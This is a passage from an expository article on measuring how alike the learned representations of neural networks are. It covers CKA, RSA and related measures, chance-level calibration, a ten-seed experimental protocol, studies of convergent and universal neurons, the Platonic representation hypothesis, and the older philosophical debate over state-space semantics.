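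The next table shows which changes to a layer affect each score. It also includes the average canonical correlation, which Roeder and colleagues used. None of the scores changes if we double every activation in a layer or add a constant to a unit. The last two columns give the scores for the invented networks A and B, and for A and a copy of A whose second unit's activations are multiplied by 10.

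| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Stretching single units | Any invertible linear map | A and B | A and stretched A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | No effect | Changes | No effect | Changes | 0.75 | 1 |
| Best rotation | No effect | No effect | Changes | Changes | 1 | 0.67 |
| RSA (straight-line distance) | No effect | No effect | Changes | Changes | 1 | −0.51 |
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Changes | Changes | 1 | 0.36 |
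| Linear regression | No effect | No effect | No effect in Y, changes in X | No effect in Y, changes in X | 1 | 1 |
| Canonical correlation | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | 1 | 1 |

A and B have identical similarity structures, so RSA gives 1. CKA also gives 1, because its numerator and denominator are both 6.15. The units match less well. Pairing unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2 gives correlations of 0.91 and 0.59, an average of 0.75. The other pairing gives 0.98 and 0, because B has no counterpart to A's dog unit. Correlations over three inputs are a very rough guide, but two networks with the same units in a different order would score exactly 1.

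The perfect scores in the last two rows are not evidence that the networks are similar. If three points don't lie on a line, some linear map plus a constant will take them to any other three points, so almost any two networks with two units would have scored 1. Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general result. If a measure is unchanged by invertible linear maps, and the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, the measure generally gives the same score whatever the layer represents. Such measures therefore need many more inputs than units.

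### Which differences should count

Some researchers had argued that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear change to a layer, because the next layer's weights can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues object that such changes affect training. Even in a linear network, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different seeds have similar directions of largest variance, so a measure that ignores scale misses something the networks share. I think both sides are right, but about different questions. Canonical correlation can test whether two layers carry the same linearly readable information. We need RSA or CKA to test whether they place the same inputs close together.

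Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a check on the measures. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which ought to be the one in the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the versions of canonical correlation. The last range is mostly no better than guessing among about ten layers. In transformers, every measure did reasonably well, and one form of canonical correlation did slightly better than most of the others.

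The check assumes that corresponding layers are the most alike, which is reasonable for networks of the same design. But the check can't show that two layers with a high CKA have most of their content in common, because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose that two layers share one direction, which carries half of the variance in each, and that the other half is spread evenly over ten directions that are unrelated between the networks. CKA is then 100/110 ≈ 0.91, while linear regression gives 0.5 and the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/11 ≈ 0.09, although all three values are correct.

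### Moving a readout from one network to another

We can also test placement by training a linear readout on one network and applying it to the patterns of another. If the two networks share the same placement, the readout should work without any alignment. If they don't, we can align the second network's patterns with the first's and see how much alignment it takes for the readout to work.

Network A's readout gives the wrong scores when applied directly to B, as in the example of drift. After swapping B's units, the readout gives the cat 0.8, the dog 1 and the truck −0.8, which wrongly puts the dog above the cat. Rotating B's patterns back by 53 degrees instead gives the right scores. A rotation is therefore necessary and sufficient to align these two networks.

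In real networks, we have to estimate the alignment from data. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a least-squares match between the activations of two networks and uses the quality of the match as a similarity index. Such a match is most accurate in the directions with the most variance, but a readout may depend on directions with less. We can test whether the match is good enough for the task by applying the readout to the aligned activations.

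The alignment should be fitted without class labels on one set of images, and the readout tested on another. A linear map has more freedom than a rotation, with 4,096 adjustable numbers for 64 units compared with 2,016. More importantly, a linear map followed by a linear readout is itself a linear readout of the second network. If the transfer works only after a linear map, this shows that the second network contains the information, but not that it arranges its patterns the same way as the first.

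### Scores that arise by chance

Unrelated layers can get high CKA scores if they are wide and there are few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random tables. When both have P units and N inputs, it simplifies to

CKA by chance ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

With 1,000 images, two layers of 64 units would score about 0.06 by chance, and two convolutional layers with 8,192 activations each about 0.89. Real activations are correlated with each other, so they behave like fewer independent units. This usually lowers the chance score, but the score can still be large.

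Murphy and colleagues show how this can distort a real comparison. They compared the layers of two vision networks with magnetic recordings and brain scans of people looking at pictures. They then shuffled the brain data, so that a network's pattern for one picture was paired with the brain's response to another. Shuffling left the CKA scores unchanged for the magnetic recordings and lowered them only slightly for the brain scans. Debiased CKA, a corrected version of the measure that leaves out the products of each input with itself, was about zero for all the shuffled data. When the pictures matched, only the brain scans gave a positive score, and it was small.

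According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), debiased CKA averages exactly zero over random shufflings of m inputs, and its mean square is 2/(m(m − 3)). With 1,000 images, chance alone would typically give a value about 0.0014 from zero, so a debiased CKA of 0.01 would be clear evidence of a relationship, but a very weak one.

Shuffling works for any measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose the following procedure:

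1. Calculate the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network K times and calculate the score each time.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value.
4. Find the threshold τ that only the top 5% of all the scores exceed. The calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the real score is below τ.

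If the threshold is 0.89, for example, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes a calibrated score of 0.01/0.11 ≈ 0.09. Networks A and B can't pass this test because three inputs have only six possible orders, including the correct one, so the p-value can't be much below 1/6.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises chance scores further. Gröger and colleagues used random numbers to generate pairs of models with 2 to 128 layers, and found that the highest CKA between any two layers rose with depth even though the models shared nothing. To correct for this, they also find the highest score in each shuffled comparison and use those maxima as the baseline. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* explains that the highest chance score comes from the layers with the most effective dimensions, and that it can grow faster than the observed maximum as models get larger. Calibration can then reverse a trend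 with model size. Choosing one layer in advance avoids both the inflated chance scores and this reversal.

An ordinary shuffle is also a weak test for classifiers. Two accurate networks both separate cats from trucks, so their similarity structures will agree to some extent simply because they learned the same labels. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs require restricted shuffles, and the same idea can separate agreement about classes from agreement about individual images. If we shuffle only within classes, each cat is paired with another cat, and any agreement that disappears must have been about individual images. If both layers had fully collapsed, no agreement would disappear, because all cats would have the same pattern within each layer.

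### Inputs with confounded properties

Shuffling can't show which properties of the inputs two networks both encode. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and a second on copies with one added pixel, whose position identified the class. They chose the ten positions, one per class, so that classes with similar patterns in the first network had pixels close together.

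The second network classified images perfectly when they had the pixel, but was near chance when they didn't. The first network was equally accurate with and without the pixel. Yet on test images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was low on images without the pixel. When the positions of the pixels didn't follow the first network's distances, the score was much lower even on images with the pixel.

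Real photographs are unlikely to be arranged like this, so Dujmović and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the positions followed only the natural hierarchy of the categories. For example, animate things were near each other, and faces were near other faces. The network that relied on the pixel then matched human brain responses as well as a network trained on natural images did. Real categories that are close in the hierarchy tend to share colours, textures and shapes, so two systems could use different properties and still have similar distances. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show that this explains any particular published result.

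This matters less for tests of placement, where the networks have the same training data and design. But networks trained on the same photographs from different random seeds can all learn the same shortcut, such as using blue backgrounds to identify ships. High agreement between them is then evidence that they share a similarity structure, but not that the structure reflects what people mean by "ship". The practical check is to change the test images and see whether the networks still agree.

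### A protocol for ten seeds

The following experiment uses a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that is small enough to run on one graphics card and has a last hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. The thresholds are conventions, and fixing them before looking at the results matters more than their exact values.

1. **Train.** Train ten networks from ten seeds with the same design, data and settings. Save a copy of each before training. Continue only if their test accuracies are within two percentage points of each other, since the claim is about networks that do the task equally well.
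2. **Divide the test images.** Use 5,000 for fitting alignments and 1,000 others, 100 from each class, for all measurements. Keep the remaining 4,000 for trying out the code. Record the 64 activations for every image and leave out units that are never active.
3. **Measure grouping by class.** For each network, calculate how often an image's pattern is closer to that of another image of its class than to that of an image from a different class. Do the same for the untrained copy and for the raw pixels.
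4. **Compare similarity structures.** Calculate debiased CKA and RSA for all 45 pairs of networks and average each measure over the pairs. Then shuffle the images separately for each network and calculate the two averages again, 999 times. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffles within classes. Shuffling the averages gives one p-value for each measure, which avoids treating the 45 pairs as independent when each network appears in nine of them.
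5. **Match units.** For each pair, find the best one-to-one matching on the fitting images and its average correlation on the measurement images. Call the average over all pairs M. Then give one network of each pair a random rotation, match again, and call the new average R. Calculate g = (M − R)/(1 − R), which is 1 if the networks have the same units in a different order and 0 if units match no better than random directions. Do the same for the untrained copies. ReLU outputs are never negative and rotated ones often are, so the original axes might have a small advantage before any learning.
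6. **Transfer readouts.** Apply each network's own output layer to the patterns of each of the others: directly, after the best reordering, after the best rotation, and after the best linear map. For the rotation, match the averages and overall scale of the two layers first. As a control, fit the linear map to shuffled images too.
7. **Change the images.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the measurement images in greyscale, and again with their borders covered, where most of the background is. Record the accuracy as well, because a network that no longer recognises the images is a poor test of what it shares with others.

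The decision rule has four parts.

- *Similar inputs get similar patterns* if the figure in step 3 is higher for the trained network than for both baselines in all ten cases. If training made no difference, all ten networks would beat their untrained copies with a probability of only 1/1,024. If the trained networks don't consistently do better, the test gives no support to the claim that training groups inputs by class.
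- *The networks share a similarity structure* if both measures in step 4 have a p-value of at most 0.05 under the ordinary shuffle. If the result disappears under the shuffle within classes, they share an arrangement of classes but there is no evidence that they agree about individual images. The size of the scores should be reported alongside the p-values, since with 1,000 images even a trivial resemblance will be significant.
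- *Only the numbering of the units is arbitrary* if g is above 0.9. *The axes are arbitrary too* if g is below 0.1 and no higher than in the untrained copies. Anything in between means that training favours some axes without fixing them. To see how much this depends on particular networks, calculate g again ten times, leaving out one network each time. If the conclusion changes, ten seeds are too few.
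- *The placement differs between networks* if readouts fail when applied directly but come within five percentage points of the second network's own accuracy after some alignment. The simplest alignment that achieves this indicates the row of the earlier table to which the networks belong. If direct transfer already works, the claim of arbitrary placement is false for these networks, however low the matching score.

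## What comparisons of trained networks have found

Two trained networks can differ only in their random seed, or also in their design and the kind of data they learned from. Changing only the seed is the smallest of these differences, so the agreement between single units in such networks is roughly the most we can expect.

### Vision networks with different seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For every unit in one copy, Li and colleagues found the unit in the same layer of another copy whose activity on the validation images correlated most strongly with its own. They also fitted a linear map that predicted each unit from all the units in the other copy's layer. (A "unit" here is a channel, which applies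 the same weights at every position in the image.)

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with a partner above 0.5 | Lowest error of the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% | 0.162 |
| 2 | 256 | 63% | 0.337 |
| 3 | 384 | 37% | 0.383 |
| 4 | 384 | 8% | 0.423 |
| 5 | 256 | 25% | 0.436 |

Some units had almost perfect counterparts in the other network, while others had none. When Li and colleagues allowed each unit to be matched only once, some units ended up with much worse partners. They suggest the reason may be that networks use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one of the six has to be matched with an unrelated unit.

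To test this, they penalised the absolute size of the map's weights, which pushes most of them to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was then enough to predict each unit of the other network, with an error of 0.235. In the second layer, the average was 2.5 units, with an error of 0.392. The strongest penalty gave errors of about 0.5 in every layer, which is presumably the error when the map predicts nothing. Clustering the units of both networks together also produced small groups, including one of four units from one network and three from the other that all responded to green objects.

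The poor predictions in the upper layers are weak evidence that the networks differ there. A map fitted with a small penalty had a lower error than one fitted without, although a map without a penalty can always do at least as well on the data used to fit it. The fitting may therefore have stopped too early, and Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand the poor results. They also didn't compare the matches with those of randomly rotated layers, so we can't tell how many correlations above 0.5 would arise without any special role for single units.

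Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, set a stricter test. They trained five networks from different seeds for each of several VGG and ResNet designs, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Two groups of units match if weighted sums of either group can reproduce every unit in the other. The error must be no larger than a fraction ε of the length of the unit's activity vector, which lists its values for all inputs. The procedure for finding the largest match is simple:

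1. Start with all the units of a layer in both networks.
2. Remove every unit that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce within ε.
3. Repeat, since each removal leaves fewer units to predict with, until no more units drop out.

Wang and colleagues found that very few units in most convolutional layers matched across networks, and almost none did in deep networks. Layers near the input matched better, as did layers near the output when the networks were accurate. They attribute this to the networks having the same inputs and outputs. Even in these layers, they found hardly any matches between single units or small groups.

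Much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results comes from the criterion for a match. For centred activations, a partner with a correlation of 0.5 leaves an error of √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87, so it counts as a match only if ε is at least that large. The test can also find no matches when the similarity structures largely agree. Suppose, as in the earlier example with a CKA of 0.91, that two layers share only one direction, which accounts for half the variance. If every unit has the same mixture of shared and unshared activity, the error for each is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and no units match if ε is smaller than that. Wang and colleagues ask whether their networks had learned different things or whether matching subspaces was the wrong measure.

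Dong, Liu and Hu (2019), in *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, measured how well a linear map predicts one network's last hidden layer from that of a network trained with a different seed. Across networks with 5 to 15 layers, the map explained 63.4% to 87.5% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 53.6% to 65.9% on CIFAR-100. Dong and colleagues emphasise the unexplained variance. They count two representations as the same only if a linear map relates them, and they read the results of Li and Wang as evidence that networks largely fail to converge.

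For a five-layer network trained to make its patterns a nonlinear function of another network's, a linear map between the two still explained 51.2% of the variance. Linear maps explained more for the ordinary CIFAR-10 pairs, but in some cases not much more. Part of the explained variance must also reflect agreement about classes rather than individual images.

The claim that trained networks learn similar patterns holds well for the directions with the most variance, which is why centered kernel alignment (CKA) could reliably match corresponding layers. In the first layer, most units in one network have a counterpart at a different position in another, but in the middle layers most do not. Similar units can also differ in scale. In the second layer of the networks Li and colleagues compared, a unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units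 in two others averaged about 27.

### Units that recur in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models of the same size that differed only in their seed. They studied the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, where an activation function acts on each unit separately, not the positions of the residual stream. For every unit in one model, they did the following:

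1. Record its activation on 100 million tokens of text.
2. Find the highest correlation with any unit in another model.
3. Find the highest correlation again after mixing the other model's units at random within each layer, which approximates a rotation.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2, and average the difference over the four other models.

Gurnee and colleagues call the difference the excess correlation, and they call a unit universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal units, but three models are too few to establish this.

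These percentages depend on a demanding and somewhat arbitrary threshold. A unit that correlates at 0.3 with random mixtures qualifies only if its correlation with a partner exceeds 0.8, and one that correlates at 0.5 with random mixtures cannot qualify. The figures are best read as the share of units that clearly recur, since many weaker matches fall below the threshold.

The universal units were mostly inactive but occasionally responded strongly, as we would expect of units that detect one specific thing. Many responded to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one unit responded to the letter and to words beginning with it. Some units were active when the previous token contained a comma, at certain positions in the text, or in medical writing. Several units often had nearly the same function, and 105 responded to the start of the text, so there are fewer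 distinct functions than universal units.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in the second half of the model, more and more units raise the predicted probability of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Near the end, units that lower such probabilities become more common. This progression was very consistent across the five seeds, so the networks have similar kinds of unit at each depth even where they don't share individual units.

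Two other roles are less obvious:

- One unit in the last layer had large outgoing weights but hardly changed the ranking of the tokens. When the researchers forced its activity up, the final normalisation step shrank all the scores to compensate, and the model's predictions became less confident.
- Another unit made an attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, attend more to the start of the text. Attending there adds very little to the head's output, so the unit in effect turns the head off.

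A follow-up by Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used 5 million tokens and followed GPT-2 small through training. It is not an independent replication, because the five models appear to be the same ones, at earlier stages. The share of universal units depended much more on the threshold than on the stage of training:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
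|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of the units that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing all the universal units changed the predictions substantially, while silencing all the others, about 94% of the feed-forward units, changed them very little. It would be remarkable if so many units contributed so little, so this result needs confirmation before anyone builds on it. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal units tend to have larger weights, so silencing one usually removes more than silencing an ordinary unit does.

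Other studies compare larger structures across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) reports training models from nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course, but a few runs were outliers, so a comparison of only two or three seeds could be misleading. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how strongly the attention heads of a small model respond to different kinds of token. The maps for four seeds had the same overall layout but differed in details, and these differences remain unexplained. De Varda and colleagues (2026) compared residual streams across families of newer, larger models and found only a slight advantage for the original axes.

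The language-model results favour a strong form of the placement claim, with some exceptions. The numbering of units is arbitrary, and most units have no close counterpart in another trained network, even under a different number. A few per cent do, and many of these respond to simple properties of text that any language model has to track.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks with different designs can't be expected to share units, and their layers may differ in size, but they can still represent the same inputs as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks increasingly do this. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" can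 have the same ball as their source, so a good enough model of either images or text should come to represent the ball in the same way.

Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the ten other inputs with the closest patterns in one network, make the same list for the other network, and calculate the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs. If each list held only one neighbour, networks A and B would score 1. Network A and its stretched copy would score 1/3, because only the dog keeps its nearest neighbour.

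Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by how many of 19 visual tasks each did well after transfer, and measured the overlap within each group on photographs of places. The most capable models were the most alike. But training methods varied along with ability, and some networks had only random weights, so the capable models may resemble each other partly because they were trained in similar ways.

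Their comparison of language and vision models partly avoids this problem. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared the neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. Language models that agreed more with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

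But the agreement rose to only about 0.16, meaning that on average about 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. With 1,024 pairs, we would expect about 0.1 (10 × 10/1,023) by chance, so the agreement is far above chance, but most of the neighbours are different. Huh and colleagues leave open how much of this mismatch is noise. They also accept that some information exists in only one kind of data. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

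Huh and colleagues offer three arguments for why convergence should increase with scale. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possibilities. Second, larger models can compute more functions, so two of them are more likely to both be able to compute the best one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would also leave fewer possibilities. The first two arguments apply more directly to the functions that networks compute than to their hidden patterns. As Braun and colleagues showed with their elephants, a network can keep its predictions while its similarity structure changes drastically. The third argument could also explain why hidden patterns converge, but only if the tendency towards simplicity includes something like a preference for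 small weights and activations.

### Correcting for width and depth

More capable models usually have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise similarity scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions, using their shuffling method to calibrate the scores. They used 1,024 picture-caption pairs and 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model, with between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per picture-caption pair. For each combination, they calibrated the highest score across all pairs of layers.

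They asked how strongly each measure rose with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The overlap of neighbours changed little because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the layer. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs but still uses their distances, and it showed no agreement after calibration. The models therefore grew more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. With video instead of still pictures, the overlap of neighbours again rose with the language model's ability, provided the video model was large enough.

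Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis that they converge on the same overall geometry, which would guarantee the same neighbours. Networks can have the same neighbours and still differ in overall geometry.

The evidence against global convergence is less decisive than the evidence for shared neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is much smaller than 0.86, but it isn't zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* also points out that calibrating a maximum over layers can overcorrect for large models. This may have removed part of a real trend. These results compare pictures with text, so they don't contradict the high CKA between vision networks that differ only in their seed.

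### Which relations survive

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison had changed two things at once. The overlap of neighbours is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, they needed a global measure that also ignores the size of distances, and they based it on a minimum spanning tree:

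1. Start with 1,024 inputs and no links between them.
2. Link the pair with the closest patterns, then the next closest, and so on. Skip any pair that existing links already connect, directly or through other inputs.
3. Stop when all the inputs are connected, which takes 1,023 links.
4. Build one tree from the vision model's patterns and another from the language model's, and calculate the share of links that appear in both.

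Network A's tree links the cat to the dog and the dog to the truck. The tree for the stretched copy of A links the cat to the dog and the cat to the truck, so the two trees share one of their two links. Two unrelated trees on 1,024 inputs would share about two of their 1,023 links.

A study by You and colleagues used the same kind of calibration and again compared 204 combinations of models. The overlap between trees was above chance for every combination and generally rose with model size. Ranking the combinations by this overlap gave almost the same order as ranking them by the overlap of neighbours (rank correlation 0.968). The study concludes that convergence extends to global structure if one compares only which inputs are linked.

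However, a spanning tree captures less global structure than this suggests. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the input to the others. A tree on 1,024 inputs therefore contains at least 512 nearest-neighbour links, about half of its links. The two measures overlap by construction, which probably explains much of the close correlation. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. There is still little evidence for agreement between distant groups of inputs.

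They then required the distances to agree as well. Each shared link or neighbour counts fully if its distance is the same in both models, after dividing by a typical large distance in each. Otherwise it counts for

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The last two columns give the agreement as a share of its value when distances don't matter.

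| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The score must fall as τ gets smaller unless the distances agree exactly. A simple model gives an estimate of how much they differ. If the difference between their logarithms averages 0.16 and follows an exponential distribution, the expected weight is τ/(τ + 0.16), which gives 86%, 38% and 6%. The fit is rough because the scores are calibrated maxima over layers, but it suggests that the two distances for a shared neighbour typically differ by about 17%.

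Agreement to within 17% is not enough to show that two models share distances, because distances within a single model can differ by that much. In Bullinaria's version of NETtalk, the standard deviation of the distances was 15% of their mean. Two distances picked at random from such a layer would differ by about 17% on average.

Better evidence is that agreement rose less with model size as the test became stricter, both for neighbours and for tree links. Local and global agreement diverged only under very strict tests. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the combinations still agreed about neighbours more than chance would predict, compared with 40.2% for tree links. The same results appeared in 143 combinations of video and language models, and when the researchers replaced straight-line distance with an estimate of distance along the curved surface on which the patterns lie.

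These results support a modest version of the similarity claim across different kinds of data. Larger models are more alike in which inputs they place close together, but most of an input's neighbours still differ between models, and there is no evidence that the models converge on the same distances.

### Shared reality or shared data

Huh and colleagues claim that capable networks become alike, and that they do so because they all model the same reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects this Platonic explanation. It objects that the "reality" in the Platonic hypothesis is a collection of events and their probabilities, not a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. Knowledge of those probabilities would be a representation, but the Platonic hypothesis doesn't specify what it would look like.

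*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an older difficulty from the philosophy of mind. If a pattern occurs both for horses and for cows seen on a dark night, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents horses or "horses or cows in the dark". Agreement between two networks doesn't help, because both may respond to the same mixture. Even networks that use different properties can look alike. Dujmović and colleagues' networks had similar distances between their patterns, although one relied on an added pixel.

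Shared training data is a more ordinary explanation for the agreement. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models learn largely from photographs that people chose to take and publish. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, so a network trained on its labels indirectly receives some of the structure of language. Models trained on pictures together with their captions agreed more with language models than other vision models did, and the agreement fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

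Shared training data can't fully explain the similarity between networks, at least in any simple sense. Some of the vision models were trained without labels or captions, and the language models were trained without images, yet the neighbours in every combination of models overlapped more than chance would predict. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of places could exchange layers through a learned linear connection and still perform well. If two datasets with no examples in common lead to similar neighbours, the similarity must come from something that both datasets reflect.

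That common source could be the world or the human habits that determine what gets photographed and written about, and these comparisons can't separate the two. A better test would change the data while leaving the world alone, for example by training one model on pictures in which cows appear only on beaches. If cows moved closer to boats than to sheep in the model's similarity structure, that structure would reflect the data rather than the world. Comparisons between seeds can't show this because they hold the data fixed. They do establish how much structure two networks share when they differ only by chance, whatever the source of that structure.

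## What follows if only relative position is shared

When two networks place the same inputs close together but use different units, it isn't obvious whether they represent the same things. The modern dispute began in 1989, when Paul Churchland proposed that what an activation pattern represents depends on its position in activation space. In his early examples, each axis of the space stood for a property, and a pattern's value on that axis gave the degree to which the property was present.

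The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two people then share a space only if their axes stand for the same properties. To check this, we would need to know when two properties have the same meaning, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve. Two brains also have different numbers of neurons and different connections, so their axes could hardly ever match.

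As Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, recounts, Churchland revised his theory in 1998. Content now depended on a pattern's position relative to the other patterns, whatever the axes stood for. For each category, Churchland took the average pattern, or prototype, and imagined lines joining all the prototypes into a solid. Two networks represent the categories alike if their solids have the same shape. He also gave a formula, in which d and d′ are the lengths of the same line in the two networks:

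similarity = 1 − average of |d − d′| / (d + d′).

Networks A and B score 1 on this formula, and A and its stretched copy score 0.55. But differences in overall scale also lower the score. If we double every activation in A, the score falls to 0.67 although the shape hasn't changed. Churchland relied instead for evidence on a measure from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that avoids this fault.

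### Colours in four encodings

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, correlated the distances between patterns in one network with those in another. This method was later called representational similarity analysis, here with straight-line distances. Neuroscientists adopted it for a similar reason. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to compare models with brain activity without first deciding which unit corresponds to which recording channel.

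Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The database gave the light that each sample reflected at 61 wavelengths, and the first experiment used 12 of these measurements. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs:

- The "real" encoding used 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each of the 12 measurements as eight binary digits, which took 96 input units.
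- The Gaussian encoding spread each measurement over five units as a bell-shaped bump.
- The sequential encoding ignored the light. It numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and gave each digit to one input unit.

The sequential code still carried some information about colour, because the database listed all the reds first, then all the yellows, and so on.

In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and five networks with different starting weights learned each encoding. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were also high, above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian encodings. But these three encodings were already similar before any learning. The distances between real inputs correlated almost perfectly with those between Gaussian inputs, and at about 0.6 with those between binary inputs.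 The sequential encoding is the better test because its distances were almost unrelated to those of the others. The networks that used it correlated somewhat less with the rest.

The second experiment dropped the binary and Gaussian encodings, used all 61 measurements for the real one, and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.934 for each encoding. The hidden distances correlated only weakly with the input distances (0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one), so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. Their agreement is good evidence that networks don't need the same number of hidden units to arrange the inputs similarly.

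The evidence about different senses is weaker. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks with the real encoding and those with the sequential encoding was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, a plausible explanation that they didn't test. They published a fuller version of the work in 2000, and Townsend repeated its experiments with similar results.

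### When the overall score hides a disagreement

Townsend then applied the method to networks that recognise people from photographs. One dataset had 80 photographs of ten people, and the other had 165 photographs of fifteen. He ran separate correlations for the distances between all the images, between prototypes (one for each person), and between different photographs of the same person.

| Distances compared | Ten people, 80 hidden units | Ten people, 5–25 hidden units | Fifteen people, 80 hidden units | Fifteen people, 5–25 hidden units |
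|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Prototypes | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Images of the same person | 0.66 | under 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks seem to agree when we compare all the images, but they arrange the people in almost unrelated ways. The overall agreement can come entirely from the fact that both networks being compared tell the ten people apart. The 80 photographs form 3,160 pairs, 280 of which show the same person twice, and every accurate network puts the two photographs in these pairs closer together than in the rest. Suppose the average distance is smaller by G for these pairs, and all other variation in the distances is unrelated between the networks, with a standard deviation of 0.13G. The correlation across all pairs is still about 0.83.

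Networks with 80 hidden units did arrange the prototypes similarly. This could be because they were wider, or because they were all the same size, whereas the smaller networks varied in size. The task also matters. Townsend's colour networks developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour. Neighbouring colours reflect similar light, but a network can learn to name ten people without representing any two of them as more alike than another two. Since Churchland's theory is about the arrangement of prototypes, the overall correlation can't be taken as support for it.

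### Whether equal distances give equal content

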